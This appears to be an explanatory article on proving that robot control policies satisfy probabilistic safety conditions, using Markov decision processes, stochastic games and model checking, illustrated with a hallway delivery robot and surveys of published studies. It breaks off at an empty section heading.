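# Proving that robot control policies meet safety and appropriateness conditions, using Markov decision processes and probabilistic temporal logic

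## What is a side condition on a robot's policy?

A control policy is the rule a robot uses to choose its next action. A side condition is a requirement that the policy must satisfy whatever else it achieves. For example, a delivery robot must avoid touching anyone on at least 99.9% of its trips, however fast it delivers. Engineers commonly test such requirements by running the robot and counting failures. They can instead build a mathematical model of the robot and its surroundings and prove by computation that the policy satisfies the condition in that model.

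The model must include chance, because people move unpredictably and sensors and motors err. The usual choice is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the robot chooses actions and the outcomes are random. To make the requirement exact enough for a computer to check, researchers write it in probabilistic temporal logic, a family of formal languages for statements such as "the probability that the robot ever touches somebody is at most 0.05". The checking is called probabilistic model checking. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces its first algorithms to the 1980s, when the aim was to establish that randomised algorithms were correct. It was applied to robots later, and guarantees about them are in demand now. In 2026, researchers at Penn, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford warned that efforts to align AI with human values fall dangerously short in robotic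 systems, according to Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*.

### A hallway with somebody in it

Markov decision processes come from operations research. In *The 10,000 Facets of MDP Model Checking*, Baier, Hermanns and Katoen revisit a problem Richard Bellman posed in 1957. A machine produces good or defective items and sometimes breaks down at random. Its owner must decide when to inspect it, repair it or wait, and the sensible choice today depends on later costs.

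*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for the model checker Storm, defines an MDP as a finite set of states, one of which is the initial state; a finite set of actions, not all of which are available in every state; a probability distribution over the next state for each state and each action available there; and a set of labels for the states. These probabilities describe only what happens after an action is chosen, so a policy is needed to choose the action.

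Suppose a robot carrying a hot drink down a hallway finds a person standing there. Four states are enough for a first model: the hallway is occupied, the hallway is clear, the robot has delivered the drink, or the robot has made contact with the person. The trip starts in the "occupied" state.

| State | Action | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| occupied | PASS | delivered with probability 0.9, contact with probability 0.1 |
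| occupied | WAIT | clear with probability 0.5, still occupied with probability 0.5 |
| clear | GO | delivered with probability 0.99, contact with probability 0.01 |

Every action takes one step, and the trip ends at "delivered" or "contact". Formally, the trip then stays in that state forever, and no more steps are counted. Volk and colleagues end their example, a board game, with the same kind of loop. The aim is to finish quickly, with the side condition that the probability of contact over the whole trip is at most 0.05.

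"Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and the chosen action. In the model, a person who has stood in this hallway for ten steps is therefore exactly as likely to move off in the next one as a person who has only just stopped, which is not true of real people. A modeller can split "occupied" into several states, such as one for somebody passing through and another for somebody deep in conversation, but this makes the model larger, and models grow quickly. In the Storm tutorial, a cut-down version of a children's board game about picking fruit before a raven arrives has 90 states, and the full version has around 22,500.

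The requirement refers to states by their labels. A label, or atomic proposition, is a basic fact that is true or false in each state. The two useful labels here are "delivered" and "contact", each true in one state only. In a model with thousands of robot positions, hundreds of states might carry the label "contact", and the side condition could still refer to all of them with that one word. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, use the labels "goal" and "hazard" on a small grid, where a robot that tries to move east from one of the cells succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise stays put. They can then ask for the greatest probability of reaching the goal without first entering the hazard, and they need not mention any particular cell.

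### From a policy to a probability

The probability of contact in the hallway depends on what the robot does, so it has no definite value until the robot's choices are specified. A policy (also called a controller, a strategy or a scheduler) specifies them. With every choice fixed, only chance remains, and the result is a purely random process called the Markov chain induced by the policy. Every event in that chain has a definite probability.

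The simplest policies are memoryless and deterministic: the robot looks only at the current state and always takes the same action in it. The hallway admits just two of them, since "clear" offers no choice. If the robot always takes PASS, the trip lasts one step and the probability of contact is 0.1. If it always takes WAIT until the hallway clears, the calculation is only slightly longer. Write c for the probability of contact starting from "occupied". After one step of waiting the hallway is clear half the time, and GO then brings contact with probability 0.01; the other half of the time the robot is back where it began. So

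c = 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × c,

which gives c = 0.01. The same reasoning about time gives an average of two steps of waiting and one of going, three in all.

A policy can also be randomised, so that the robot chooses its action at random, or history-dependent, so that the choice depends on the past as well as the present state. Under a randomised policy, the robot might take PASS with probability 0.2 and WAIT with probability 0.8 in "occupied", drawing afresh at every step. Under a history-dependent policy, it might wait for at most two steps and then squeeze past if the person is still there. The second robot needs a counter, so its Markov chain must distinguish "occupied, first look", "occupied, second look" and "occupied, third look". Because the chain may have to track history in this way, Baier and colleagues remark that the chain induced by a policy may even be infinite. The same arithmetic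 works for both of these example policies.

| What the robot does in "occupied" | Average steps | Probability of contact | At most 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| always PASS | 1 | 0.1 | no |
| always WAIT | 3 | 0.01 | yes |
| PASS with probability 0.2, otherwise WAIT | 2.33 | 0.04 | yes |
| WAIT up to twice, then PASS | 2.5 | 0.0325 | yes |

These figures are calculated exactly from the model, not estimated by simulating trips and counting spills, and a reader can check the last column by hand. The calculation doesn't show whether the 0.9 and 0.5 it starts from are accurate.

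### Why not simply punish contact?

The model represents the robot's task as a reward, a number assigned to taking an action in a state. If the robot should finish quickly, each step has a reward of −1. The value of a policy in a state is the total reward the robot can expect to collect from then on, so in "occupied" always taking PASS has value −1 and always taking WAIT has value −3. Many authors discount later rewards to keep infinite sums finite. The hallway model doesn't need discounting because the trip eventually ends with probability 1 under any policy.

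By this measure, a drink spilled after one step is as good as one delivered after one step. The reward could include a penalty for contact in place of a side condition, but no penalty makes the third or fourth row of the table the single best choice, although both satisfy the bound and are faster than waiting. Always waiting takes two more steps than always passing and lowers the probability of contact by 0.09, so the two policies tie when the penalty for a contact is 2/0.09, or about 22 steps. The best policy is to pass at once if the penalty is smaller, in which case one trip in ten ends in contact, and to wait for as long as it takes if the penalty is larger. At the exact tie, all four policies are equally good, including the one that violates the bound.

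A penalty sets a rate of exchange between speed and contact, so the designer of the hallway robot, who already knows the limit is 0.05, would have to work backwards to find a rate that respects it. A side condition states the limit directly. Finding the right rate is even harder when the robot learns from experience and nobody has the table of probabilities. Pathak, Metta and Tacchella (2014), in *Is verification a requisite for safe adaptive robots?*, took it as already demonstrated that learning with several objectives is not enough to make a robot's behaviour safe overall, and therefore argued for formal methods.

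### The proposal of Pathak, Pulina and Tacchella

*A Case for Robust AI in Robotics* (Pathak, Pulina and Tacchella, 2015), a short position paper from an Italian workshop on AI and robotics, gives the clearest statement of the general idea. Researchers picture robots that interact freely with humans, other living creatures, other robots and inanimate objects, and they tacitly assume that these interactions will be smooth. Smooth here means having desirable properties, ranging from safety to appropriateness. Pathak, Pulina and Tacchella argue that Markov decision processes are a reasonable model for this vision, and that ensuring smoothness amounts to giving robots policies "provably compliant with side conditions expressed in probabilistic temporal logic".

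They justify the choice of MDPs by pointing to how widely the model is used. Planning under uncertainty, reinforcement learning (in which a machine finds a policy by trial and error, guided by rewards) and optimal control all rest on MDPs, so a technique for making MDP policies dependable would be useful in all of them. This is a good reason for researchers to work on the problem, but a weaker reason to accept the model's assumption that a person in a hallway behaves randomly, with fixed probabilities.

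The second half of the thesis, that smoothness amounts to compliance, is a stronger claim. It holds only if the states, labels and thresholds include every property that matters. A robot that always takes WAIT satisfies the hallway's side condition by a wide margin, but it might spend those two steps a hand's breadth behind the person's back with a steaming cup. None of the four states records how close it stands. The thesis is easier to defend as a claim about what a designer can prove than as a definition of good behaviour, because a designer can check any part of smoothness that they can express in this form.

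Pathak and colleagues formalise the thesis as the "Markov decision problem with probabilistic side condition". The ordinary Markov decision problem is to find the policy with the greatest value. The new problem adds a formula, in the logic PCTL, that must hold in the Markov chain that the policy induces. They surveyed the methods then available and found limitations in each. Learning methods that build the requirement into the rewards don't need to know the probabilities in advance, but they offer no formal guarantee. Planning methods and constrained MDPs, which keep expected costs within bounds, can be precise, but only if the probabilities are known. Model checkers can test a finished policy, and repair methods can alter one that fails. None of the optimising methods they surveyed covered the case in which the probabilities are unknown and the best policy is randomised.

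One example of the challenge involves a robot and a person who share a workspace. The robot watches the person carry out a task and at some point must step in, either to help or to finish the job alone. It learns how to do this offline in a simulator, because trial and error around a person could easily injure them. The scenario has two stages.

In the factory, experts record data from a trainer, configure the robot, and let it learn a policy in simulation. They then check the policy against the side condition in a model based on the trainer's data. If the check succeeds, they ship the robot. If it fails, they can reshape the rewards or revisit the configuration or the data.

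At home, the buyer may calibrate the robot to its new surroundings and adjust its behaviour to their preferences. The robot therefore observes its user and learns again in simulation, and its policy is checked again in a model based on the user's data. A policy that fails is repaired and rechecked. Pathak and colleagues' diagram of this stage also includes an outcome in which the robot cannot operate safely and has to be reset.

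The second check matters because a proof applies to one model, and moving the robot to a new home changes the model. Suppose the factory has approved the hallway robot that always waits, with its contact probability of 0.01, but the buyer's hallway is so narrow that GO leads to contact with probability 0.06. Then the same policy has a contact probability of 0.06 and violates the bound. PASS is presumably no safer in a narrow hallway than in a wide one, so there may be no acceptable policy. Pathak and colleagues did not claim to have solved the problem in this setting. They thought the methods available in 2015 could not solve it satisfactorily, and proposed combining learning, model checking and repair. *Testing a learn-verify-repair approach for safe human-robot interaction* (2015), by the same three authors, reports on one such combination.

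### What exactly is the problem?

The formal definition in the proposal deserves a closer look, because as it stands it has no solution in cases where a sensible answer plainly exists. Pathak and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another when its value is at least as great in every state. A solution to their problem is then a policy that

- is at least as good as every other policy, and
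- induces a Markov chain in which the formula holds.

In the hallway example, all policies have the same value in "clear", so only "occupied" matters. There, always taking PASS has value −1, and every other policy has a lower value because any chance of waiting makes the trip longer on average. PASS is therefore the only policy that meets the first requirement, but its contact probability is 0.1, so it fails the second. Taken literally, the problem has no solution, even though three policies in the table above satisfy the side condition. More generally, the literal problem has a solution only when one of the unconstrained best policies already satisfies the side condition, in which case the condition hardly constrains anything.

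Pathak and colleagues cannot have meant this, because they close the paper by recommending changes to the rewards that would lead to a "sub-optimal but safe policy", and no such policy could meet the first requirement. The useful reading is that a solution is a policy that satisfies the formula and is at least as good as every other policy *that also satisfies it*. Three years earlier, in *Path-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Teichteil-Königsbuch (2012) had already defined the problem this way, as a search for the policy with the greatest reward among those that satisfy a given set of formulas. His motivating example is a controller for a nuclear plant that should meet demand while keeping the probability of certain reactor failures below a threshold. He wanted to replace the habit of optimising first, checking afterwards and then "magically" modifying the model when the check fails.

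His version also fixes where the robot starts, which the definition of Pathak and colleagues leaves open. If the hallway's side condition had to hold from every state, it would have to hold from "contact", where the probability of contact is already 1, so no policy could comply. Starting from "occupied" avoids this problem. A fixed start also gives each policy a single number to compare. Without one, when policies differ in many states, one compliant policy may be better from some states and another from others, with none best from every state.

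Even the repaired definition can fail to pick out a policy, for either of two reasons. The first is that no policy complies. Surveys tend to assume that at least one does. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025), for example, defines the "feasible policy set" as the policies that respect all the limits and then assumes that it is not empty. In the hallway, this assumption holds for a bound of 0.05 but fails for a bound of 0.005. Even a robot that waits as long as possible must eventually take GO and runs a risk of 0.01 when it does, so meeting the lower bound would require a different robot or a different hallway.

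The second reason is that there may be compliant policies but no best one. If the side condition were "less than 0.05" instead of "at most 0.05", the robot could always gain a little speed by taking PASS slightly more often, so for every compliant policy there would be a faster one that also complies. Sprauel, Kolobov and Teichteil-Königsbuch (2014), in *Saturated Path-Constrained MDP*, found that a related class of problems, with all-or-nothing conditions such as "the system must never enter this state", generally has no optimal policies. This matters little in engineering, where a policy very close to the limit of what compliant policies can achieve is good enough.

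### Checking a policy and finding one

Verification takes an existing policy, forms the Markov chain and checks whether the side condition holds, as we did for the robot that always waits, using the equation for c. Synthesis starts from the MDP and the side condition and produces a policy that meets the condition. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a clear recent trend from verification towards synthesis, most apparent in robotics, where the hope is for policies that are correct by construction.

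Verifying an MDP usually means something stronger than verifying a policy. In Kwiatkowska and colleagues' 2022 definition, an MDP satisfies a formula only if the formula holds under every policy. The hallway MDP fails that test because of PASS. A compliant policy still exists, so the synthesis problem has a solution, and the robot that always waits satisfies the formula when its policy is checked alone. The stronger definition suits a system whose choices belong to an adversary or to nobody in particular, whereas a robot's designer controls the choices and can rule out PASS.

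Synthesis is the harder task, and the hallway example begins to show why. If the only goal were to make contact as unlikely as possible, a memoryless deterministic policy would suffice, as it does whenever the goal is just to maximise or minimise the probability of reaching some set of states. The designer would compare 0.1 with 0.01 and have the robot wait. When speed also matters and the bound still applies, memoryless deterministic policies are no longer enough. One of the two violates the bound and the other takes three steps, while a robot that passes with probability 0.2 meets the bound and takes an average of 2.33 steps. Kushwaha and colleagues report Eitan Altman's general result that the best policy in a finite constrained MDP may have to be randomised. A designer who would rather not have a robot act at random in front of people can use the counter instead and accept an average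 of 2.5 steps.

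## How can people, animals and objects be put into the model?

So far, the model has represented the person in the hallway by little more than a 0.5 probability of leaving whenever the robot waits. A modeller can write the table of transition probabilities by hand for one robot and one person, but not for a crossing with five pedestrians, because every arrangement of the five needs its own rows. Modellers usually describe each person, vehicle or object in a separate small model and use a program to combine these models into one MDP.

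### Building the model from parts

In *Incremental Temporal Logic Synthesis of Control Policies for Robots*, Wongpiromsarn, Ulusoy and colleagues (2012) show how to model a self-driving car that has to get through a pedestrian crossing. The modeller first chooses the state variables, the quantities the model must track, which here are the positions of the car and each pedestrian. Because positions vary continuously, the modeller divides the road into a few cells and records only which cell each agent occupies. The modeller also divides time into steps, in which all the agents move at once. The car is modelled as a small MDP with actions such as stopping and accelerating, and each pedestrian as a Markov chain with fixed probabilities of moving from one cell to another.

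A state of the combined model is a list that gives the state of every part, and the probability of a combined step is the product of the separate probabilities:

P((s, t), a, (s′, t′)) = P_car(s, a, s′) × P_ped(t, t′).

If accelerating takes the car into the next cell with probability 0.9, and a pedestrian steps off the kerb with probability 0.3, both happen in the same step with probability 0.27. A combined state has all the labels of its parts, such as "car in cell 2" and "pedestrian 3 in cell 2". A collision is any state in which the car and some pedestrian have the same cell number.

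The product rule assumes that the pedestrian and the car move independently of each other. The hallway example only partly meets this assumption. The person is either in the way or gone, and the robot is still at the start, delivered, or in contact. That makes six combinations, which reduce to the four states used earlier because the person's state doesn't matter once the trip has ended. The WAIT row of the table is a plain product, but the PASS and GO rows are not. Their chance of contact is 0.1 if the person is in the way and 0.01 if not, so the robot's part of the model has to refer to the person's state.

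If cells or time steps are too large, the model can misjudge collisions. With cells two metres wide, it counts a robot passing a person at arm's length as a collision. If the steps are too long, a robot and a person in neighbouring cells can swap places in one step without ever sharing a cell, so the model misses a serious collision.

A common clock can also be unsuitable. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) describes a farm robot, its object detector and a nearby person, each acting at its own pace. The authors found this hard to express with the single clock of PRISM, a widely used model checker. Their PRISM model, generated automatically from a description in a robotics language, was larger than they had expected.

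Saccon, De Martini and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Generation of MDPs Using Logic Programming and LLMs for Robotic Applications*, automate even the formal description of the scene. A domain expert describes the scene in ordinary prose, for instance a vehicle that must cross a factory floor among workers without an emergency stop. A large language model translates the prose into facts and rules in the logic programming language Prolog, first for the initial state, then for the actions, and then for the rewards. A human checks and corrects the result. Another program then starts from the initial state, applies every action whose preconditions hold, records the states that can follow, and repeats this until it finds no new states. Storm computes a policy for the finished MDP.

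The human check matters most for the probabilities. If one outcome of an action can lead to several states, for example because the rules mention "a block" and there are two blocks, the program divides the probability equally between them. This may be a sensible guess, but the finished table doesn't show which probabilities were guessed and which were measured.

### What will the other person do?

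A person modelled as a Markov chain acts according to fixed probabilities. The modeller can also leave some of the person's choices open, or treat the person as an opponent who does whatever is worst for the robot. These assumptions lead to guarantees of quite different strength, as a small variation on the hallway example shows.

Suppose two kinds of people stand there. Passers-by leave with probability 0.5 at each step, as before. Talkers, who are deep in conversation, leave with probability 0.1. The robot cannot tell them apart, and four people in five are passers-by. The table gives the probability of contact under the four policies from the previous section.

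| What the robot does in "occupied" | Passer-by | Talker | Average over both | Person who never leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always PASS | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| always WAIT | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| PASS with probability 0.2, otherwise WAIT | 0.04 | 0.074 | 0.047 | 0.1 |
| WAIT up to twice, then PASS | 0.0325 | 0.083 | 0.043 | 0.1 |

If the designer trusts the four-in-five estimate and averages over the kinds of person, three policies respect the bound of 0.05. If the bound must hold for each kind of person, only the robot that always waits complies. If the person may stay for ever, that robot still complies, but it may never deliver the drink. A policy can also meet the bound on average while putting one group at higher risk. A robot that waits twice and then squeezes past does so, because it touches the person on about one in twelve of the trips on which it meets a talker.

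Wongpiromsarn and Frazzoli (2012), in *Control of Probabilistic Systems under Dynamic, Partially Known Environments*, made the same comparison for a car and one pedestrian on a road of nine cells. The car must reach the end of the road without a collision. The pedestrian has one of two habits, staying on the pavement or crossing, but which one is unknown. The car therefore keeps a probability for each habit, called a belief, and the probability of staying rises the longer the pedestrian remains on the pavement.

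In the expected-case version, the program averages the pedestrian's movements over the belief and finds the policy with the highest average chance of success, 0.9454. In the worst-case version, an adversary chooses the pedestrian's habit again at every step, from those still possible under the belief. The highest chance of success that a policy can then guarantee is 0.9033. If the required success probability were at least 0.92, some policy would meet it in the expected-case version, but none would in the worst-case version.

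The expected-case figure is correct only if the beliefs are correct, whereas the worst-case figure holds however the pedestrian switches between the two habits. Neither figure covers a pedestrian with a third habit, such as stopping in the road to pick up a glove.

The worst-case policy is slightly less cautious than the policy for the averaged model, and makes the car accelerate in two situations where the other does not. Wongpiromsarn and Frazzoli don't explain the difference in full, but they point out that under the averaged model the pedestrian eventually crosses with probability 1, so a car that waits will get a clear road. An adversary can keep the pedestrian on the pavement indefinitely, in which case waiting gains nothing. Assuming the worst about people therefore doesn't always make a robot more cautious around them, especially when the requirement includes reaching a destination.

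### Games against a person

A stochastic game extends an MDP from one decision-maker to two or more. Each state belongs to one player, who chooses an action there, and that action determines the probability of each possible next state. A program finds the robot's best guaranteed probability of success by repeatedly updating the value of every state. It uses the best action for the robot in the robot's states and the worst action for the robot in the other player's states.

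In *Stochastic Games for Interactive Manipulation Domains*, Muvvala, Wells and colleagues (2024) argue for games as the general model of a robot arm and a person who handle the same objects. They object to Markov chains because people act on their own aims. They also object to reactive synthesis, an older approach that has no probabilities and treats the person purely as an adversary. A person who can intervene without limit can undo everything the robot does, so researchers had to cap the number of interventions to get any strategy at all. With a cap of 30, the robot acts after the thirtieth intervention as though there will never be another, even though the first 30 are good reason to expect more.

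Muvvala and colleagues tried two replacements for the cap. In the first, the person gets one action for each robot action. The person can still undo all the robot's work, so the robot cannot guarantee that it will finish. In the second, there is a 5% chance at every state that the person stops interfering for good. The robot can then finish, but its guarantee depends on that 5%, which is a modelling choice rather than a measurement.

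A robot and a human also played noughts and crosses, each with a "trembling hand" that might put a marker in the wrong cell. When the robot's goal was to win, it tended to play near crowded cells, where a misplaced marker had fewer free cells to land in. When its goal was to keep the human from winning, it left as many free cells as possible around the human's best move, so that the human was more likely to miss. An MDP could represent the slips but not the human's strategy, and a game without chance could not represent the slips.

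Games are less realistic models of people than they appear. Muvvala and colleagues describe the human as having a hidden objective, but their algorithm gives the human only one objective, to make the robot fail, and so treats the person as an adversary whose power is limited by chance. This assumption is a sound basis for a guarantee, since a real person can hardly do worse, but it poorly predicts how a colleague will behave. *Let's Collaborate* (2022) seeks a middle way by using regret, the gap between what the robot achieves and what it could have achieved had it known how the person would act. A robot that minimises regret has a reason to try cooperating, because ignoring a helpful person would lead to high regret.

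All these models can leave out how a robot and a person react to each other. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, objects to treating people as moving obstacles and instead models a driver as an approximately rational agent who responds to what the autonomous car does. For example, if the car edges towards the next lane, an attentive driver there might slow down to make room. To represent this in an MDP, the probabilities of the person's actions must depend on the robot's action, which the simple product rule doesn't allow.

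### People, from recorded behaviour

Kwiatkowska and colleagues list some of the sources researchers have used for the numbers that describe a person in the model: patterns learned from the clinical records of diabetes patients with insulin pumps, expert judgements converted into error rates for pharmacy staff, and a driver model built in a cognitive architecture (a general computer model of how people think). *Model Checking For Safe Navigation Among Humans* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2018) gives the most detailed method for modelling people who move around near a robot.

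Their person walks along a path with three tasks: follow the path, avoid obstacles and pick up litter. The model of this behaviour comes from earlier experiments in virtual environments and from inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from what people do to the rewards that would explain it. For each task, a table gives a score to each possible movement (left, straight on or right), depending on the distance and angle to the nearest relevant thing. The person's weights for the three tasks combine these scores into one score q for each movement. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

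probability of movement i = exp(qᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(qⱼ/τ).

The temperature τ controls how much the person's choice of move varies. Suppose the scores for left, straight on and right are 0.9, 1 and 0.5. With τ = 0.1, the probabilities are about 0.27, 0.73 and 0.005, so the person seldom makes the lowest-scoring move. With τ = 1, they are about 0.36, 0.40 and 0.24, so the person moves almost at random.

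The scores depend only on the nearest obstacle, and when two obstacles are equally near, the data don't show which one the person is attending to. Junges and colleagues leave this choice open, so the model of the person is itself an MDP. Adding a robot that can turn or move forward makes the model a stochastic game, in which the robot's policy must meet its conditions whichever way the open choices are made. They consider a person who ignores the robot and one who avoids it as if it were a fixed obstacle. If a tie-breaking rule determines which obstacle counts, the person's side has no open choices and the game reduces to an MDP.

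They used such an MDP to measure how prioritizing speed affects safety on an 8 × 8 grid. One policy gets the robot across without a crash within 10 steps with probability 0.92, and within 30 steps with probability 0.93. Another is slightly less likely to succeed within 10 steps (0.90) but more likely to succeed within 30 (0.99). A designer who can tolerate slower trips can therefore use the second policy to cut failures within 30 steps from 7 in 100 to 1 in 100.

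Model checking also exposed flaws in the learned model of a person. On a 20 × 20 grid, most simulated walks took more than 30 steps to reach the other side, because the learned rewards favour visiting points along the path and don't penalise walking in circles. The simulated people also had a substantial chance of walking off the edge of the grid, and some odd entries in the tables led to odd behaviour. Junges and colleagues thought it quite likely that their model contradicted published observations of how people walk. The robot's guarantees apply to these simulated people. Designers can use such checks to find flaws in a human model before trusting any policy computed from it.

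In other applications, the person operates the machine. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) studies a wheelchair that blends its user's commands with those of an automatic assistant. Five participants steered a simulated wheelchair to a target while avoiding a randomly moving vacuum cleaner, and three others flew a simulated surveillance drone. Inverse reinforcement learning turned each participant's commands into a randomised policy. The wheelchair model, on an 8 × 8 grid, has 2,304 states, and the drone model, with two enemy aircraft, has 15,625.

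One participant's learned policy reached the target safely with probability 0.546, short of the required 0.7. The assistant's job is then to change the commands just enough to meet the requirement, which is a form of repair. For that, the learned policy must resemble the real person. Cubuktepe and colleagues calculate that 1,060 demonstrations are needed for the computed probability of success to lie within 0.05 of the true one with 99% confidence. The figure agrees with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, by which n independent samples suffice if

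2 exp(−2n × 0.05²) ≤ 0.01.

Halving the permitted error to 0.025 would take four times as many, about 4,240. The calculation also assumes that the person steers consistently, always tries to satisfy the requirement, and doesn't change their steering in response to the assistant. Cubuktepe and colleagues acknowledge these limitations. The last assumption seems especially doubtful, because people often steer differently when they notice a machine correcting them.

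More data wouldn't remove the difficulty if they came from the wrong situation. The theory in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) allows a pedestrian's behaviour to depend on the robot's actions, but the paper's model was trained on recordings of pedestrians with no robot present. It can capture how pedestrians make way for one another, but may not capture how they make way for a robot.

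### Doors and movable objects

Objects can change, and people can move them. Medina Ayala, Andersson and Belta (2011), in *Temporal Logic Control in Dynamic Environments with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees*, modelled a building with 16 corridors, ten intersections and six doors that open and close at random. Their robot must reach a destination through safe regions, or through relatively safe ones that have a power supply.

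Medina Ayala and colleagues make each state a pair of adjacent regions, such as "now in corridor 3, previously in intersection 2", because the robot's next move depends partly on where it has come from. This gives 64 states. Recording all six doors in every state would multiply the number by 2⁶, to 4,096, so they record a door only in the states where the robot is next to it. Each of those states splits in two, open and closed, so the total cannot exceed 128. The drawback is that the model no longer records whether a door is open once the robot moves away. They also assume that doors change only when the robot makes a move, and that an open door stays open while the robot is beside it.

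The best policy has a calculated success probability of 0.425, and its success rate over 500 simulated trips was 0.416, which is well within sampling error. This is good evidence that the calculation is correct, but weaker evidence about real buildings, because the robot's transition probabilities came from the same simulator. Success was less common when the robot knew less about the doors or had faulty door sensors.

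Loose objects are harder because they can be almost anywhere. *Finite-Horizon Synthesis for Probabilistic Manipulation Domains* (Wells, Kingston and colleagues, 2021) considers a robot arm that builds an arch from blocks while a person moves the same blocks. The paper names the places that matter to the task, including the gripper, and groups all other places into one called "else". A state records which place each block is in. A new time step begins whenever this arrangement changes, so time is measured in events rather than seconds.

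If the person moves a block, the robot stops and chooses again. Suppose the person does nothing with probability 0.4, and the robot's attempt to pick up a block succeeds with probability 0.9 when undisturbed. The attempt then succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and fails with probability 0.04. With probability 0.6, the person moves a block first. Wells and colleagues took the person's probabilities as given, and say that modelling humans was not their focus.

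When the model includes a cooperative person, the robot's plan relies on that person's help. In one scene, the robot picks up the top block of the arch before the supports are in place, expecting the person to place them, and has an 80% chance of completing the task correctly. Reactive synthesis finds no strategy for this scene because it requires guaranteed success even in the worst case. The 80% figure depends on how helpful the modeller assumed the person would be. If the person does not place the supports, the robot has to put the block down again.

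### Animals

Pathak and colleagues included other living creatures in their vision of smooth interaction, but nobody appears to have published a proof that a robot's policy satisfies a side condition in a model that includes an animal. The mathematics would be the same as for a person, but the data is missing. For example, a cat in the hallway could have states such as asleep, sitting and walking, and the label "contact" would apply as it does to a person.

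Suppose the model must predict whether the cat flees in the next second, and that this depends on whether the cat is awake, whether the robot is near, at a middle distance or far away, and whether it moves slowly or fast. That makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 situations. Estimating the probability of flight to within 0.05 takes 1,060 observations per situation, by the same bound that gave 1,060 demonstrations above, or 12,720 altogether. More would be needed in practice, because observations of the same cat a second apart are not independent, and other cats may behave differently. Most of the recordings would show a sleeping cat and a distant robot. The most important situation is a fast robot close to an awake cat, which a careful experimenter would avoid creating. Animals also get used to machines, so the model might need a variable for how often the cat has met the robot.

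A designer could instead run a trial and count contacts, without modelling the animal's habits. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one encounter in 1,000 ends in contact, the trial would need 2,995 independent encounters with no contact, because 0.999²⁹⁹⁵ is just under 0.05. The result would apply only to the robot, policy and kind of animal tested.

A game needs less data. If the designer knows that the animal can cover at most two cells per step, the model can leave open which cell within that range it moves to. A policy that is safe against every such movement relies only on the animal's top speed, not on its habits. But a robot mower that allows for a hedgehog's worst possible move may have to stop whenever one is near. Herding needs a model in which the animals respond to the robot, because the robot's purpose is to change where they go. If the sheep were modelled as a Markov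 chain in which their movements didn't depend on the robot, no policy could herd them.

### How quickly the model grows

Each agent multiplies the number of states, whatever kind of agent it is. A hallway 10 metres long and 2 metres wide, divided into half-metre squares, has 80 cells. A robot and one person can occupy them in 80² = 6,400 ways, a robot and two people in 512,000, and a robot and four people in about 3.3 billion. Halving the side of each square gives every agent four times as many cells, so the model with a robot and two people grows by a factor of 4³ = 64, to about 33 million states. Adding two doors that can each be open or closed would multiply that by four.

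Wongpiromsarn, Ulusoy and colleagues measured how modelling pedestrians as moving affects computing time at their pedestrian crossing. The car and each of the five pedestrians have three possible positions. The car also has one of three statuses (arrived, collided or still on its way), so with all five pedestrians there are 3 × 3⁵ × 3 = 2,187 states. The researchers first computed a policy with all the pedestrians standing still, then computed further policies, letting one more pedestrian move each time. They tested every policy in the full model, with all five moving.

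| Pedestrians that the policy takes into account | States | Seconds to compute | Probability of success with all five moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 27 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 81 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 243 | 1.95 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 729 | 10.35 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 2,187 | 171.17 | 0.80 |

The number of states triples with each pedestrian, but the computing time eventually grows much faster. Reusing intermediate results cut the total time to about 160 seconds, and the 0.67 policy was ready within 12 seconds. A designer short of time could stop there, because a policy that ignores some pedestrians may be good enough. The check of the side condition would still have to include all five, because a proof doesn't cover pedestrians it leaves out.

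Adding locations enlarges the model much as adding people does. In the games of Muvvala and colleagues, a model with five objects has 148 states with four locations and 2,304,288 with nine. Computing a strategy took 0.04 seconds with four locations and more than 11 minutes with nine. With ten, the program that builds the model ran out of memory. Junges and colleagues modelled a person on an 11 × 11 grid with seven features (obstacles, pieces of litter and points along the path). Adding a robot raised the number of states from about 94,000 to 74 million, and building that game in the form from which they could extract a strategy took up to 200 hours.

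Some of this growth comes from how the model is written. Wells and colleagues encoded the same block-stacking problems in three ways. With four blocks, a run took 122 seconds when they numbered the states one by one, and 1.1 seconds when they recorded how many blocks were in each place. With five blocks, the numbered version did not finish in 20 hours, while the other took 8 seconds. In *Efficient Symbolic Approaches for Quantitative Reactive Synthesis with Finite Tasks*, Muvvala and Lahijanian (2023) store whole sets of states as compact formulas instead of listing them, and handle problems with up to twice as many objects and locations as earlier methods could.

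Interchangeable people can also be counted rather than tracked individually. Five pedestrians with three possible positions each can be arranged in 243 ways, but if all five have the same habits, it is enough to record how many are in each position, which leaves only 21 possibilities. This saving disappears if each pedestrian has individual habits. Junges and colleagues had a similar problem because their learned model of a person contained so many different probabilities that the standard techniques for merging equivalent states barely reduced the number of states.

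## How is a requirement written in probabilistic temporal logic?

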